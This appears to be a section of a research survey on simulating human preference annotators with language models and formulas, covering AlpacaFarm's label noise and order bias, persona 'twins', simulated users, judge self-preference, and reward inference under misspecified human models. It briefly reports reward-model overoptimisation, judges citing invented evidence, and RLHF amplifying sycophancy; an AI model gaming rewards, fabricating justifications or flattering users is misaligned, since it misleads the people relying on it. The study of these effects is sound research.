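The prompt usually contains the user's request, the two answers, guidelines on what makes an answer better, and a few solved examples. The model doesn't always choose between the answers. In AlpacaFarm, the founding study of this approach, ChatGPT often replied that neither answer was better because it depended on personal preference. Dubois and colleagues made words such as "Neither" less likely and asked for a short explanation followed by a true-or-false verdict on whether the first answer was better. This produces a label for every pair but removes ties, which can be more informative than forced choices.

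The amount of noise depends on a setting called temperature. If a model gives the verdict "first is better" a probability of 60%, it returns that verdict in 60% of runs at a temperature of 1 and in every run at a temperature of 0. A temperature of 0 therefore hides how close the decision was, much as B-Pref's Oracle teacher does.

Language models also tend to favour whichever answer comes first. Dubois and colleagues randomised the order, which stops the bias from systematically helping one answer but turns it into noise. Suppose the log-odds for answer A are 1 without any order effect, and coming first adds 2 to an answer's log-odds. The model picks A 95% of the time when A comes first and 27% when it comes second, which averages to 61% instead of the 73% expected without the order effect. A learner would estimate β at less than half its true value. Asking in both orders and averaging the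 two log-odds removes the effect but takes twice as many queries. If the model returns only verdicts, the program can record a tie when the two conflict.

The model can instead score each answer separately, and the experimenter can then use the Bradley-Terry rule to turn the two scores into a choice. This avoids the order effect and lets the experimenter set β. To represent different people, experimenters add a persona to the prompt, with details such as age, country and stated values. They can also fine-tune the model on records of what people wrote or chose.

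### The AlpacaFarm annotators

Dubois and colleagues built 13 annotators from three OpenAI models, with five prompts for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for the older Davinci003. The prompts differed in format and in the number of examples, and two of them told the model to prefer long or short answers. All 13 annotators ran at a temperature of 1. For the training labels, they replaced the model's choice with a random one on half the pairs, which reverses a quarter of the labels. This also halves the cost, because the program need not query a model about the randomly labelled pairs.

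For comparison, crowdworkers judged the same kind of pairs. The researchers tested 34 candidates and kept the 16 whose verdicts matched the researchers' own on more than 70% of test questions. They later dropped one whose answers matched GPT-4's only about half the time, which slightly favours the simulator when it is compared with the rest.

The pool without flips agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of pairs, and a fourth person agreed with that majority on 66%. The best single GPT-4 prompt reached 68%. But a high agreement rate does not make an annotator realistic, because a program that always gave the most popular human answer would score higher than any individual person and would always give the same answer to the same pair.

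Dubois and colleagues measured variability, how often one judgement from a source contradicts the majority of three others from that source. It was 0.35 for people, 0.26 for the simulated pool without label flips, 0.43 for the pool with flips and 0.10 for a single GPT-4 prompt. That prompt ran at a temperature of 0, so its remaining variability probably comes from the random order of the responses being compared and from the other pairs in the same query.

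The noisy pool reproduced the overoptimisation seen with human labels, but the single prompt did not. To find out why, the researchers trained reward models on labels from the pool and from the single prompt, each with and without flips, and used them for best-of-n sampling. Without flips, the win rate kept rising as n grew, whether the labels came from one prompt or 13. With flips, it rose and then fell in both cases, most clearly with the pool. So the flips matter most in reproducing overoptimisation, and the variety of prompts adds a little. The variety may add only a little because the 13 annotators' verdicts fell into three clusters, one for each underlying model.

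The 25% flip rate was the lowest rate tested that produced overoptimisation (17.5% did not), not a measurement of human error. Raising the pool's variability from 0.26 to the human level of 0.35 would take a flip rate of only about 11% to 15%, depending on whether the pool's own inconsistency is spread evenly or concentrated on a few pairs. Random flips at that rate would probably not have reproduced the overoptimisation seen with human labels. People's labels may contain something else that makes a reward model go wrong, such as mistakes that favour particular kinds of answer.

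### Why error-free labels can still lead to overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues found clear overoptimisation even with error-free labels from a gold model, which seems to contradict the AlpacaFarm result. The results probably differ because of how easily the reward model could copy its labeller.

Gao and colleagues' learned reward models had at most half as many parameters as the gold model, and some had less than a thousandth as many. Coste and colleagues' reward models were also much smaller than their gold model, and they ranked only 60% to 75% of validation pairs correctly. In AlpacaFarm, the reward model started from a 7-billion-parameter language model. GPT-4 is surely larger, but Dubois and colleagues argue that it varies so little as an annotator that it is very easy to imitate.

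The experiments also applied different amounts of optimisation. AlpacaFarm used best-of-n sampling with n = 1,024, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5.9, while Coste and colleagues went up to 8.4 and Gao and colleagues up to 10. The single GPT-4 prompt may therefore have only delayed overoptimisation beyond the tested range. The number of labels cannot explain the contrast, because AlpacaFarm used 10,000 comparisons and Gao and colleagues about 90,000, and fewer labels should make overoptimisation appear sooner.

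### Method rankings and model quality

AlpacaFarm is meant to let researchers compare training methods cheaply. To test whether it does, Dubois and colleagues ran several methods twice, once with simulated labels and simulated judges and once with human labels and human judges. The table shows how often the judges preferred each model's answers to Davinci003's.

| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
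|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-n answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Binary FeedME (fine-tuning on preferred answers) | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Starting model, without preference labels | 36.7% | 44.3% |

AlpacaFarm ranked ten systems by simulated win rate and by human win rate, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. The ten include finished models such as GPT-4, which only needed judging. The correlation falls to 0.94 when only the models the researchers trained are counted. Only four of the ten were trained on the study's preference labels. Their order is the same in both rankings, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Two further methods did badly in simulation, so the researchers never trained them on human labels. The study therefore can't show whether the simulator ever rejects a method that would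 work with people.

The best settings did not transfer from simulated to human labels as well as the ranking did. PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model was ten times as large with human labels as with simulated ones (0.02 against 0.002), so using the simulator's setting with human labels would have constrained the model too little.

The model trained on the noisy pool's labels transferred even worse. It won only 43% of comparisons judged by humans, compared with 50% for the model trained on the single prompt's labels and 55% for the one trained on human labels. Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness to human annotators and performance.

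### Combining a language model with a choice rule

Researchers can regain control over the noise by taking the judgement from a language model and the errors from a formula. *DxHF* uses this hybrid to test an interface that splits long answers into short claims, and varies β from 0 to 10.

There are four types of simulated annotator. The first scores each answer as a whole. The second scores every claim and combines the scores. The third ignores claims that another model rates below 0.3 for relevance to the conversation. The fourth also gives extra weight to claims that closely resemble one in the other answer, to imitate a reader who compares the texts point by point. The test used 50 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, excluding very short answers, pairs whose answers differed greatly in length, and questions that need specialist knowledge.

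The fourth strategy matched the dataset's labels most often at every β. All three claim-based strategies beat reading the whole text when β was below 2, and the benefit levelled off above about 3. Part of this advantage may be an artefact of how claim scores are combined. The formulas sum them, although the second strategy is described as averaging them. If two whole answers score 0.8 and 0.6, an annotator with β = 1 picks the better one 55% of the time. If each answer has ten claims with those same scores, the sums are 8 and 6, and this rises to 88%. Summing ten claims would then have the same effect as multiplying β by ten, even if claims are no easier to judge than whole answers.

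The simulation's prediction nevertheless held in a study with 160 people. They matched the dataset's labels on 61.6% of pairs without the claim-based interface and 66.3% with it, though they took 18 seconds longer on average when using it. The gain rose to 6.4 percentage points when the researchers excluded answers given with complete certainty. This fits the simulation results, which had suggested that uncertain annotators would benefit most.

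### Personas

A persona is supposed to make the model answer as a particular person or group would. In the largest direct test, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries two years after they had rated chatbots for the PRISM dataset. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which, then ranked and rated them. Two of the models were trained on the PRISM ratings, one on everyone's combined ratings and one with an adjustment for each user. The other two were a standard model and one with a description of the user in its prompt. GPT-4o then repeated the experiment as each participant's "twin", using that person's PRISM profile.

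The twins recovered the overall ranking of the four models, but on individual judgements they agreed with their human counterparts far less often than people agreed with themselves. They also talked about different and much more uniform topics than people did, and a model's position on the screen influenced them more. The twins could therefore help researchers choose between training methods, but they would give the wrong preferences to someone studying how to serve individual users.

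Other research on personas reaches similar conclusions. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compares several prompting strategies and finds that personas give the most variable results and often the worst. They did particularly badly for some of the groups they were meant to represent, such as people aged 50 and over. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that personas work better when people mostly agree than when opinions diverge, which is when an experimenter would most want them.

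*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that imitating individuals is harder for a model than estimating a group's average, because imitation requires getting the whole spread of opinion within the group right, while the average is a single number. It also cites a study in which language models described the distribution of opinions more accurately than they reproduced it through simulated answers. An experimenter could therefore ask a model what share of a group would prefer answer A and draw labels with that probability. These labels would reproduce disagreement between people but not the persistent tastes of any one annotator, because each would be drawn independently.

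Fine-tuning on individual records doesn't automatically solve the problem. *From Fallback to Frontline* also cites a study that trained language models to behave as individual annotators and found that demographic facts alone predicted people's answers poorly. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) warns more generally that language models' judgements understate human disagreement.

### Predicting what people will judge

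Newer models have not closed the gap. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, asked six models to predict how 321 Japanese high-school students had rated feedback on their biology answers. The feedback came in six styles, and the students rated it from 1 to 3 on six criteria, such as ease of understanding.

The researchers first compared predicted and real average ratings for each combination of style and criterion. When the models had no information about the students, the correlation was 0.64 for GPT-5, 0.43 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.06 for the smallest model. Adding students' personality scores brought every model's predicted ratings closer to the real ones on average but affected the ranking inconsistently, with the correlation rising from 0.43 to 0.71 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and falling from 0.53 to 0.10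 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The ranking matters more for preference labels, because lowering all ratings by the same amount leaves every comparison unchanged.

Predicting individual ratings was harder. Without examples, correlations were around 0.1 for many models. Adding six earlier ratings by the same student raised the correlations in every case, to 0.48 at best. Past judgements thus appear more useful than a description of the person. At the group level, however, the same examples often made the larger models' rankings worse.

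Furuhashi and colleagues examined 92 cases in which at least two models overrated feedback by more than a point. In 34 of them, the feedback was in the style designed to cover everything needed for the correct answer, and it often contained arrows and other symbols. The models rated complete feedback highly, but students did not find completeness especially useful. Some models' justifications also cited invented evidence, such as agreement with a teacher's explanation that was not in their input. A model trained on such labels would produce longer and denser feedback than students want.

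Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, examine whether a language model can also imitate people's irrational choices. They gave 1,648 people six classic decision problems through a chatbot. Three problems test framing, in which the wording of an option changes its appeal, and three test status quo bias, a preference for the option one already has. Before each problem, participants had either a simple conversation or one that required them to keep track of several interlinked facts. The demanding conversation strengthened two of the framing effects and left status quo bias roughly unchanged.

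Language models then received each participant's demographic details and conversation and predicted the participant's choice. People showed a significant bias in six of the 12 combinations of problem and conversation. GPT-4.1 was right about whether there was a bias in nine of the 12 when prompted simply to act as a study participant. When prompted to be highly susceptible to bias, it was right in seven, one more than an always-biased model would get. GPT-5, though newer, was right in only four with the simple prompt.

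Even where GPT-4.1 had the same bias as people, its bias was stronger. Pilli and Nallur measured effects on a scale from 0 to about 3.1. After a simple conversation, one framing effect was 0.23 in people and 2.22 in GPT-4.1, and the bias towards staying in a current job was 0.46 in people and 2.78 in GPT-4.1. Part of the difference is probably due to running all the models at a temperature of 0, which turns a slight preference into a unanimous choice.

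GPT-4.1 also failed to reproduce the effect of mental load. The demanding conversation raised the first of these effects to 0.57 in people but lowered it to 1.98 in the model. When prompted to show bias, the model came much closer to people, with an effect of 0.35 after the simple conversation and 0.74 after the demanding one. But the same prompt produced an effect of 2.77 in an investment problem where people showed almost none. Pilli and Nallur's results suggest that a model told to act irrationally follows a textbook description of bias, regardless of how people behave in the particular case.

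Language models may still help identify which items people find difficult. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 13 language models, three doctoral students in political science and a group of crowdworkers classify the same texts with the same instructions. Models agreed more with people on texts where people agreed more with each other, and models disagreed among themselves on the same texts as people did. If this also holds for comparisons of answers, an experimenter could use disagreement among several models to decide which pairs should get more simulated errors, instead of flipping every label with the same probability.

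### Sounding human and judging as people do

Some researchers test simulated people by checking whether anyone can tell them from real ones. *SWE-Together* (2026) simulates programmers who work with a coding assistant. Four people saw pairs of sessions and guessed which contained the real user. They picked the simulated one in 46% of 312 judgements, which is not significantly different from chance. This suggests that the simulated users converse realistically, but the test doesn't measure whether they would be satisfied with the same code as real programmers.

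Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, made indistinguishability the training goal. An 8-billion-parameter model read a user's past messages and wrote the next one. A much larger model then compared this with the message the user had really written and gave a score s from 1 (the real message is clearly the human one) to 7 (the generated message is). The reward was

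$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

With the cap at 5, the model gains nothing by writing messages that seem more human than the real ones. When 360 people took the same test, they chose the generated message over the real one in 57% of chat comparisons, compared with 49% for a model only fine-tuned on human messages. For Reddit discussions, the figures were 50% and 41%.

The generated messages rarely had the same content as the real ones, however. For one version of the trained model, the average similarity on chat was only about 5%, where 100% means that the generated message made all the same points as the real one. Wang and colleagues do not regard this as a failure, since a person could say many different things in the same situation. It would be a failure for a simulated annotator, because a comparison has only two or three possible answers and the label has to match the one the simulated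 person would give.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators to write a hidden assessment of the assistant's last reply before each new message. The assessment includes a thought and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. The training data came from about 130,000 real ChatGPT conversations. Users had not rated these, so the team used Gemini 3.1 Pro to infer the assessments from the conversations.

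A separate set of 909 conversations that the users themselves rated provides a better test. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual ratings for three sizes of Gemma 3 model.

| Parameters | Prompted to act as a user | Trained with inferred assessments |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 12 billion | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 27 billion | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Training helped the two smaller models significantly, but the improvement for the largest could be due to chance. On held-out conversations with ratings inferred by Gemini, the trained models improved with size, from 0.39 to 0.43 to 0.45. The larger models apparently became better at matching Gemini's ratings without coming closer to those of real users.

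Naous and colleagues also found a trade-off between accurate judgements and realistic messages. A 12-billion-parameter simulator that produced only a rating before each message was best at predicting ratings and at criticising the assistant when real users did, but its messages were the least realistic. Adding the written thought and the other parts of the assessment made the messages more realistic but the judgements somewhat worse.

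A simulator can also object as often as real people do, but for the wrong reasons. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Luna, a simulator based on GPT-6, wrote the user's next message, and a language model judged whether the chatbot's position was correct. The table shows how often real and simulated users disputed the chatbot's reply.

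| Chatbot's reply | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user and was correct | 19% | 21% |
| Challenged the user and was incorrect | 24% | 49% |
| Endorsed the user's view and was correct | 7% | 16% |
| Endorsed the user's view and was incorrect | 12% | 58% |

Real users objected mainly to being contradicted, whereas the simulator mostly objected to errors. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user repeated the argument, but the simulator, playing that user, explained why it was wrong. According to Huang, examples teach how users talk but not when they push back. Showing Luna three real reactions to similar replies brought its overall rate of objections closer to the human rate without making it more sensitive to being contradicted.

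Simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 were exceptions, reacting to being contradicted about as strongly as real users did. But they objected far too often overall, in up to 50% of cases after a challenge, and they too objected more when the chatbot was wrong.

A language model standing in for a human annotator may notice a false claim in a fluent answer that most people would miss. Its labels will then penalise the claim, and the experiment will underestimate how much training on human labels rewards persuasive errors. Telling the model to use less of its knowledge is only partly effective. When Huang told Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown, its rate of objecting to endorsements of false claims fell from 57% to 41%, but its rate of objecting to mistaken challenges hardly changed. Withholding the facts is more reliable. Liang and colleagues' simulated shoppers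 were easy to mislead because they never saw the product table.

### Biases peculiar to language-model judges

Language models share some human biases. In AlpacaFarm, people preferred the longer answer in 62% of pairs, and the simulated pool did in 64%. People preferred answers that contained lists in 69% of pairs, and the simulated pool did in 63%. An experimenter who wants to imitate people should keep such biases, but should not keep a preference for the first answer if it is much stronger than in people, as it was for the twins in PRISM-X.

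A language model may also favour its own writing, a bias with no obvious counterpart in a crowdworker who compares two chatbot answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that a model acting as judge also favours text from models in its own family and from models that behave similarly to it. One proposed explanation is that a judge may rate text like its own higher because that text is more predictable to it.

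Self-preference bias is difficult to measure, because a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. It may also make the same mistake when answering a question and when judging the answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates these repeated mistakes from favouritism by using models of similar ability as a baseline. On a set of mathematics problems, this reduced the measured self-preference by almost 99%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers. The correction also changed which models looked most biased, so an experimenter can't rely on uncorrected figures to choose a neutral judge.

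In the AlpacaFarm training data, both answers in each pair came from the same starting model, so a judge had no answer of its own to favour. The final scoring, however, compared every system with Davinci003, which was also the model behind four of the 13 judges. If these judges favoured their own model, every system's win rate would fall, but the ranking might not change. The pool also rated two other OpenAI models higher than people did. GPT-4 won 79% of comparisons when the pool judged and 70% when people did, and ChatGPT won 61% and 53%. The judges may have favoured models from their own company, although the pool rated Davinci001, an older OpenAI model, lower than people did (24% against 33%). A pool drawn from several companies' models would make it easier to tell favouritism from a real difference in quality.

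## What happens when the learner assumes the wrong human model

Whether preference labels come from a person, a formula or a language model, the learner turns them into rewards by running its assumed human model backwards, from the recorded answers to the reward functions that make them likely:

$$P(r \mid \text{answers}) \propto P(\text{answers} \mid r)\,P(r)$$

P(r) is how plausible the learner found each reward function beforehand, which many learners ignore.

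Most research on mismatch concerns demonstrations, in which a person performs the task instead of comparing two attempts at it. The standard human model there, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that a person in situation s takes action a with probability proportional to e^{βQ*(s,a)}, where Q* is the reward they can expect if they act perfectly afterwards. With only two options, this has the same form as the Bradley-Terry rule. But a demonstrator also has to plan, so their behaviour can depart from the model in more ways.

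### A short-sighted person taken for a far-sighted one

Suppose a person can walk to a kiosk one step away, which is worth 1 to them, or to a shop four steps away, which is worth 3. If they discount rewards by a factor γ per step, they value the two trips at γ and 3γ⁴. With γ = 0.5, these are 0.5 and 0.19, so at β = 5 the person goes to the kiosk 83% of the time.

A learner knows that the kiosk is worth 1 and that β = 5, but it assumes γ = 0.9. To explain the 83%, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.56, it solves 5(0.9 − 0.9⁴x) = 1.56 for the value of the shop, x. The answer is about 0.9, so the learner concludes that the person likes the shop slightly less than the kiosk. A robot trained on this reward would choose the kiosk even if both were next door. More observations would make the learner more certain of this wrong value. If it had assumed γ = 0.5, it would have recovered the correct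 value of 3.

Now suppose the same person compares recordings of the two trips. If they add up what each trip earned, their short-sightedness makes no difference and they prefer the shop. If they instead discount rewards that come late in a recording, the learner makes the same mistake as before.

### When the bias is known and when it is not

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the cost of such mistakes with simulated people. A perfect planner can find the value V of every situation by repeating the Bellman update:

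$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Each simulated bias changes one part of this formula. A short-sighted person has a lower γ or stops after a few updates. An optimist overestimates the probability of outcomes they want, and a loss-averse person gives negative rewards extra weight.

The main test used 20 random environments, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. A simulated person acted for up to 30 steps, and the learner calculated the exact probability of each reward function. Chan and colleagues scored the learner by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. Lower scores are better, and treating all 64 functions as equally likely would score 4.2.

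When the learner knew the bias, it could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. With enough data, this was true at some strengths of every type of bias except loss aversion. A small gridworld shows why. A rational person always takes a detour around a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so the learner can tell from the path whether it is.

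The same happened in a driving simulator with four possible reward functions. Log loss was 0.69 when the simulated driver planned three steps ahead and 1.38 when the driver planned seven. The learner did no better than random guessing in the second case (ln 4 ≈ 1.39), because the more far-sighted driver behaved in much the same way under all four reward functions.

Chan and colleagues prove that for some single choices between two actions, a perfectly rational person reveals nothing about which reward function they have, while a Boltzmann-rational person's choice frequencies identify it completely. Choice noise is useful in preference labels for the same reason. It is less clear that planning biases would help, because annotators do not have to plan when making comparisons.

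Chan and colleagues then had the learner assume Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, whatever the person's real bias. This raised the log loss far more than any bias did when the learner knew about it. In some cases, the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour altogether, because a confident wrong conclusion scores worse than a guess. But an approximate correction was often enough. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength, or that confused a low γ with a limited planning horizon, usually did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

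Part of the damage may come from the fixed β, because a learner with β = 10 assumes that mistakes of any kind are rare. A learner with a lower β might have drawn weaker conclusions from the same behaviour.

### A separate β for each kind of feedback

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tests how far a better β can compensate for a wrong human model. It covers demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which a person halts the robot at a chosen point on its path. Researchers often set β to 1 for all feedback, although some kinds are harder to give than others.

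To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues asked for feedback five times on each of four reward functions that the learner already knew, and chose the β that made the answers most likely. The learner then inferred an unknown reward function from five further answers. When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, the estimated β worked about as well as the true one for all three kinds of feedback. The default β of 1 did much worse when people were noisier than a β of 1 implies, but did little harm when they were more accurate.

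Underestimating β is safer than overestimating it. Suppose an annotator picks the worse of two clips whose rewards differ by 3. With β = 1, the true reward function gives this answer a probability of 4.7%. With β = 5, the probability is about three in ten million, so one mistake is enough to make the learner almost rule out the true reward function. Underestimating β made the inferred reward values less accurate but hardly affected the resulting behaviour.

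Estimating β also helped with some people who were not Boltzmann-rational. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted and gave too much weight to the most intense moment. The agent missed 37% of the achievable improvement over random behaviour with β = 1, 11% with an estimated β and 5% with the correct model of both biases. Estimating β did not help with optimists. Their best-fitting β varied more between reward functions, so a value estimated on the known rewards was less useful for the unknown one.

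Ghosal and colleagues also simulated short-sighted comparisons, in which the annotator discounts the later rewards in each clip. Estimating β helped considerably, but only within a limited range of discount rates. Outside that range, even a learner given the exact bias could not recover the reward well.

They expect wrong beliefs about how the world works to matter less for comparisons than for demonstrations, because the annotator sees what happened in each clip and does not have to predict it. This is true of annotators who judge a clip by adding up its rewards, but those who judge it by regret have to imagine what would come next, so their wrong beliefs affect the labels, as in Dandekar and colleagues' cliff road example.

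The most informative kind of feedback also depended on β. At the same low β, comparisons revealed more about the reward than demonstrations did, but at a high β demonstrations revealed more. A noisy demonstrator can take many actions that reveal little about the reward, while the learner can choose a comparison in which either answer is informative.

In a study with seven people, slippery controls made demonstrations difficult, but comparisons were easy and participants answered them almost perfectly. Estimating β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations and made little difference for comparisons. Estimating β helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. In an experiment that uses only comparisons, a wrong β shared by all labels mainly rescales the rewards, so using a separate β for each kind of feedback should matter most when a learner combines several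 kinds.

### When a small modelling error causes a large reward error

No human model will ever be exactly right, and even a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measuring the model error by the KL divergence between the true and assumed action probabilities, and the reward error by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

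In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers earn more. If the person picks 0.95, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that θ is close to 1. Now suppose the person behaves as assumed unless θ is below 0.001, in which case they are a billion times more likely to pick a number extremely close to 0.95. Then picking 0.95 suggests that θ is close to 0. If the favoured range is narrow enough, this exception barely changes the overall distribution of choices, so the learner's model still counts as almost perfect.

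Hong and colleagues prove that such a person can be constructed for any set of observations, as long as actions vary continuously. But the quirk has to sit exactly on the observed actions, which is very unlikely in practice. They exclude it with a condition called strong log-concavity. As the reward parameters vary, the logarithm of each action's probability must follow a curve that bends downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone choose vanilla less often, raising it further cannot make them choose vanilla more often. Under this condition,

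$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

where θ* and π* are the true parameters and behaviour, and θ̃ and π̃ are the inferred parameters and assumed behaviour. Halving the error in the human model halves the limit on the reward error.

For a wrong discount rate, they show that the KL divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}$$

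where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount rates of 0.95 and 0.9, this comes to 100, which is too large to be informative. The bound shows that the error shrinks as the discount rates converge, but not that it is small.

The experiments are more reassuring, because in every case a small error in the human model led to a small error in the learned reward. In three gridworlds, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or discounted the future too heavily. In the game Lunar Lander, where the unknown reward parameter was the landing pad's position, they misjudged the engines or were still learning to play.

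Hong and colleagues also collected games from ten people and trained a program to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner assumed a mixture of this human-like behaviour and near-perfect play, and it located the landing pad more accurately as the human-like share increased. However, the learner had to infer only one number, and each increase moved the assumed model straight towards the true one, whereas a real improvement to a human model may remove one error and introduce another.

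The worst case does not carry over to pairwise comparisons, because with only two possible answers, making one much more likely visibly changes the distribution. The reassuring bound should carry over in part, because the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability is concave when rewards are a weighted sum of known features. It is curved enough to give a useful bound if the pairs vary in every feature and no reward gap is too large. For a single pair at β = 1, the factor 2/c is 8 at a gap of 0, 44 at a gap of 3 and 811 at a gap of 6, so the bound is weak for pairs with large gaps. Flipping 1% of labels makes a true gap of 10 look like 4.6. Neural reward models don't generally satisfy the concavity condition.

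### Which mismatches the standard models tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines when a learner with unlimited data is certain to find an acceptable reward function even if its model of the human is wrong. The weaker of its two standards for an acceptable reward function requires the inferred reward to have the same best behaviour as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all possible behaviours in the same order.

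| Assumed human model | Mismatches that preserve the best behaviour | Mismatches that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any person who sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy (the person values reward and unpredictability) | No simple description | A wrong weight on unpredictability only |

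None of these models tolerates a wrong discount rate. The reason is that different reward functions can produce identical behaviour. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole path, the additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting point, which no decision can affect. A learner that assumes the discount rate γ therefore cannot distinguish r from r′ and may return either. But if the true discount rate is γ₂, the additions no longer cancel, and what remains is

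$$(\gamma - \gamma_2)\sum_t \gamma_2^{\,t}\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

With γ = 0.9 and γ₂ = 0.95, an agent trained on r′ incurs a discounted penalty of 0.05Φ every time it enters a situation. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so this penalty can outweigh everything the person cares about.

Wrong assumptions about the dynamics cause a similar problem. Suppose the learner assumes that an action has two equally likely outcomes. Rewards of 10 and −10 then lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0 and 0, because both pairs average 0. If the first outcome really has a probability of 60%, the averages are 2 and 0, and the two reward functions lead to different behaviour.

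These results appear to contradict the bound of Hong and colleagues, which covers both kinds of error, but they assume that only one reward function fits the data best, so the learner never has to choose between r and r′. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function. They also require the learned reward function to produce exactly the same best behaviour as the true one, and they expect a slightly wrong discount rate to do only slight harm. If the reward function is known to reward a single kind of move, a wrong discount rate does no harm.

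Whether the problem affects comparisons depends on what annotators judge. If they add up rewards, replacing r with r′ changes a clip's total according to where it starts and ends, so the learner can use the labels to tell the two apart. The learner also needs no discount rate or dynamics to interpret such labels. Regret, however, is the same under r and r′. Skalse and Abate's theorem covers anything that can be calculated from a reward function, including regret-based labels. A learner that assumes the regret model therefore needs the right discount rate and dynamics to be sure of finding the right behaviour.

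### What Bradley-Terry learning recovers when comparisons do not fit it

The Boltzmann-rational model is less tolerant of wrong assumptions about the human when the learner uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. With demonstrations, the model can reproduce any set of action probabilities exactly, because each action in each situation has its own value. A Bradley-Terry learner has only one score per option, so with ten options it must fit 45 pairwise preferences using ten scores. In Xing's three-option example, most annotators preferred the better option in every pair, yet the learner ranked the wrong option first.

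*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a learner that assumes the wrong human model chooses the scores that minimise the average KL divergence between the true preference probabilities and its predictions, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The learned scores can therefore depend on which pairs people are asked about, even if their answers stay the same.

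In Xing's example, the fit wrongly ranked B above A when all pairs were equally common. If annotators compare A and B three times as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted values become 1.14 for A and 0.95 for B, which correctly puts A first. An algorithm that selects informative pairs can therefore affect which reward it learns as well as how quickly.

Pukdee and colleagues also prove that preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly when they could have come from two independent sources, one that produces winning answers and one that produces losing answers. The score of an answer is then

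$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_{\text{win}}(y)}{p_{\text{lose}}(y)}$$

An experimenter can simulate preference data by labelling a strong language model's answers as preferred and a weak one's as rejected. The Bradley-Terry model will fit these labels perfectly, but the learned reward will only measure which language model probably wrote the answer. A good fit to simulated labels is therefore not evidence that the reward reflects what people value.

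When the learner's model cannot fit the data, a simple check of the labels for bias can lead someone to expect the opposite of what the reward model learns. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with two groups of answers, a and b in one and c and d in the other. People prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time and c to b 64% of the time, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. Averaged over pairs with one answer from each group, the log-odds favour the first group, but the fitted rewards are higher on average for the second.

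The misfit may be small in practice. For the Chatbot Arena votes that Xing examined, the best set of scores lost only about 0.0013 bits per comparison after allowing for sampling error. But pooling votes across prompts may hide larger misfits on particular questions.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner whose model of the world is inaccurate. Their annotators follow the Bradley-Terry rule, but the learner cannot observe everything that matters. For example, it may observe a user's messages but not their intentions, which it has to estimate with an imperfect model of how they change. Zolnouri and Cayci bound the resulting reward error. One part of the bound comes from having too few comparisons and vanishes as more arrive, but another comes from the imperfect model and remains however many comparisons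 there are.

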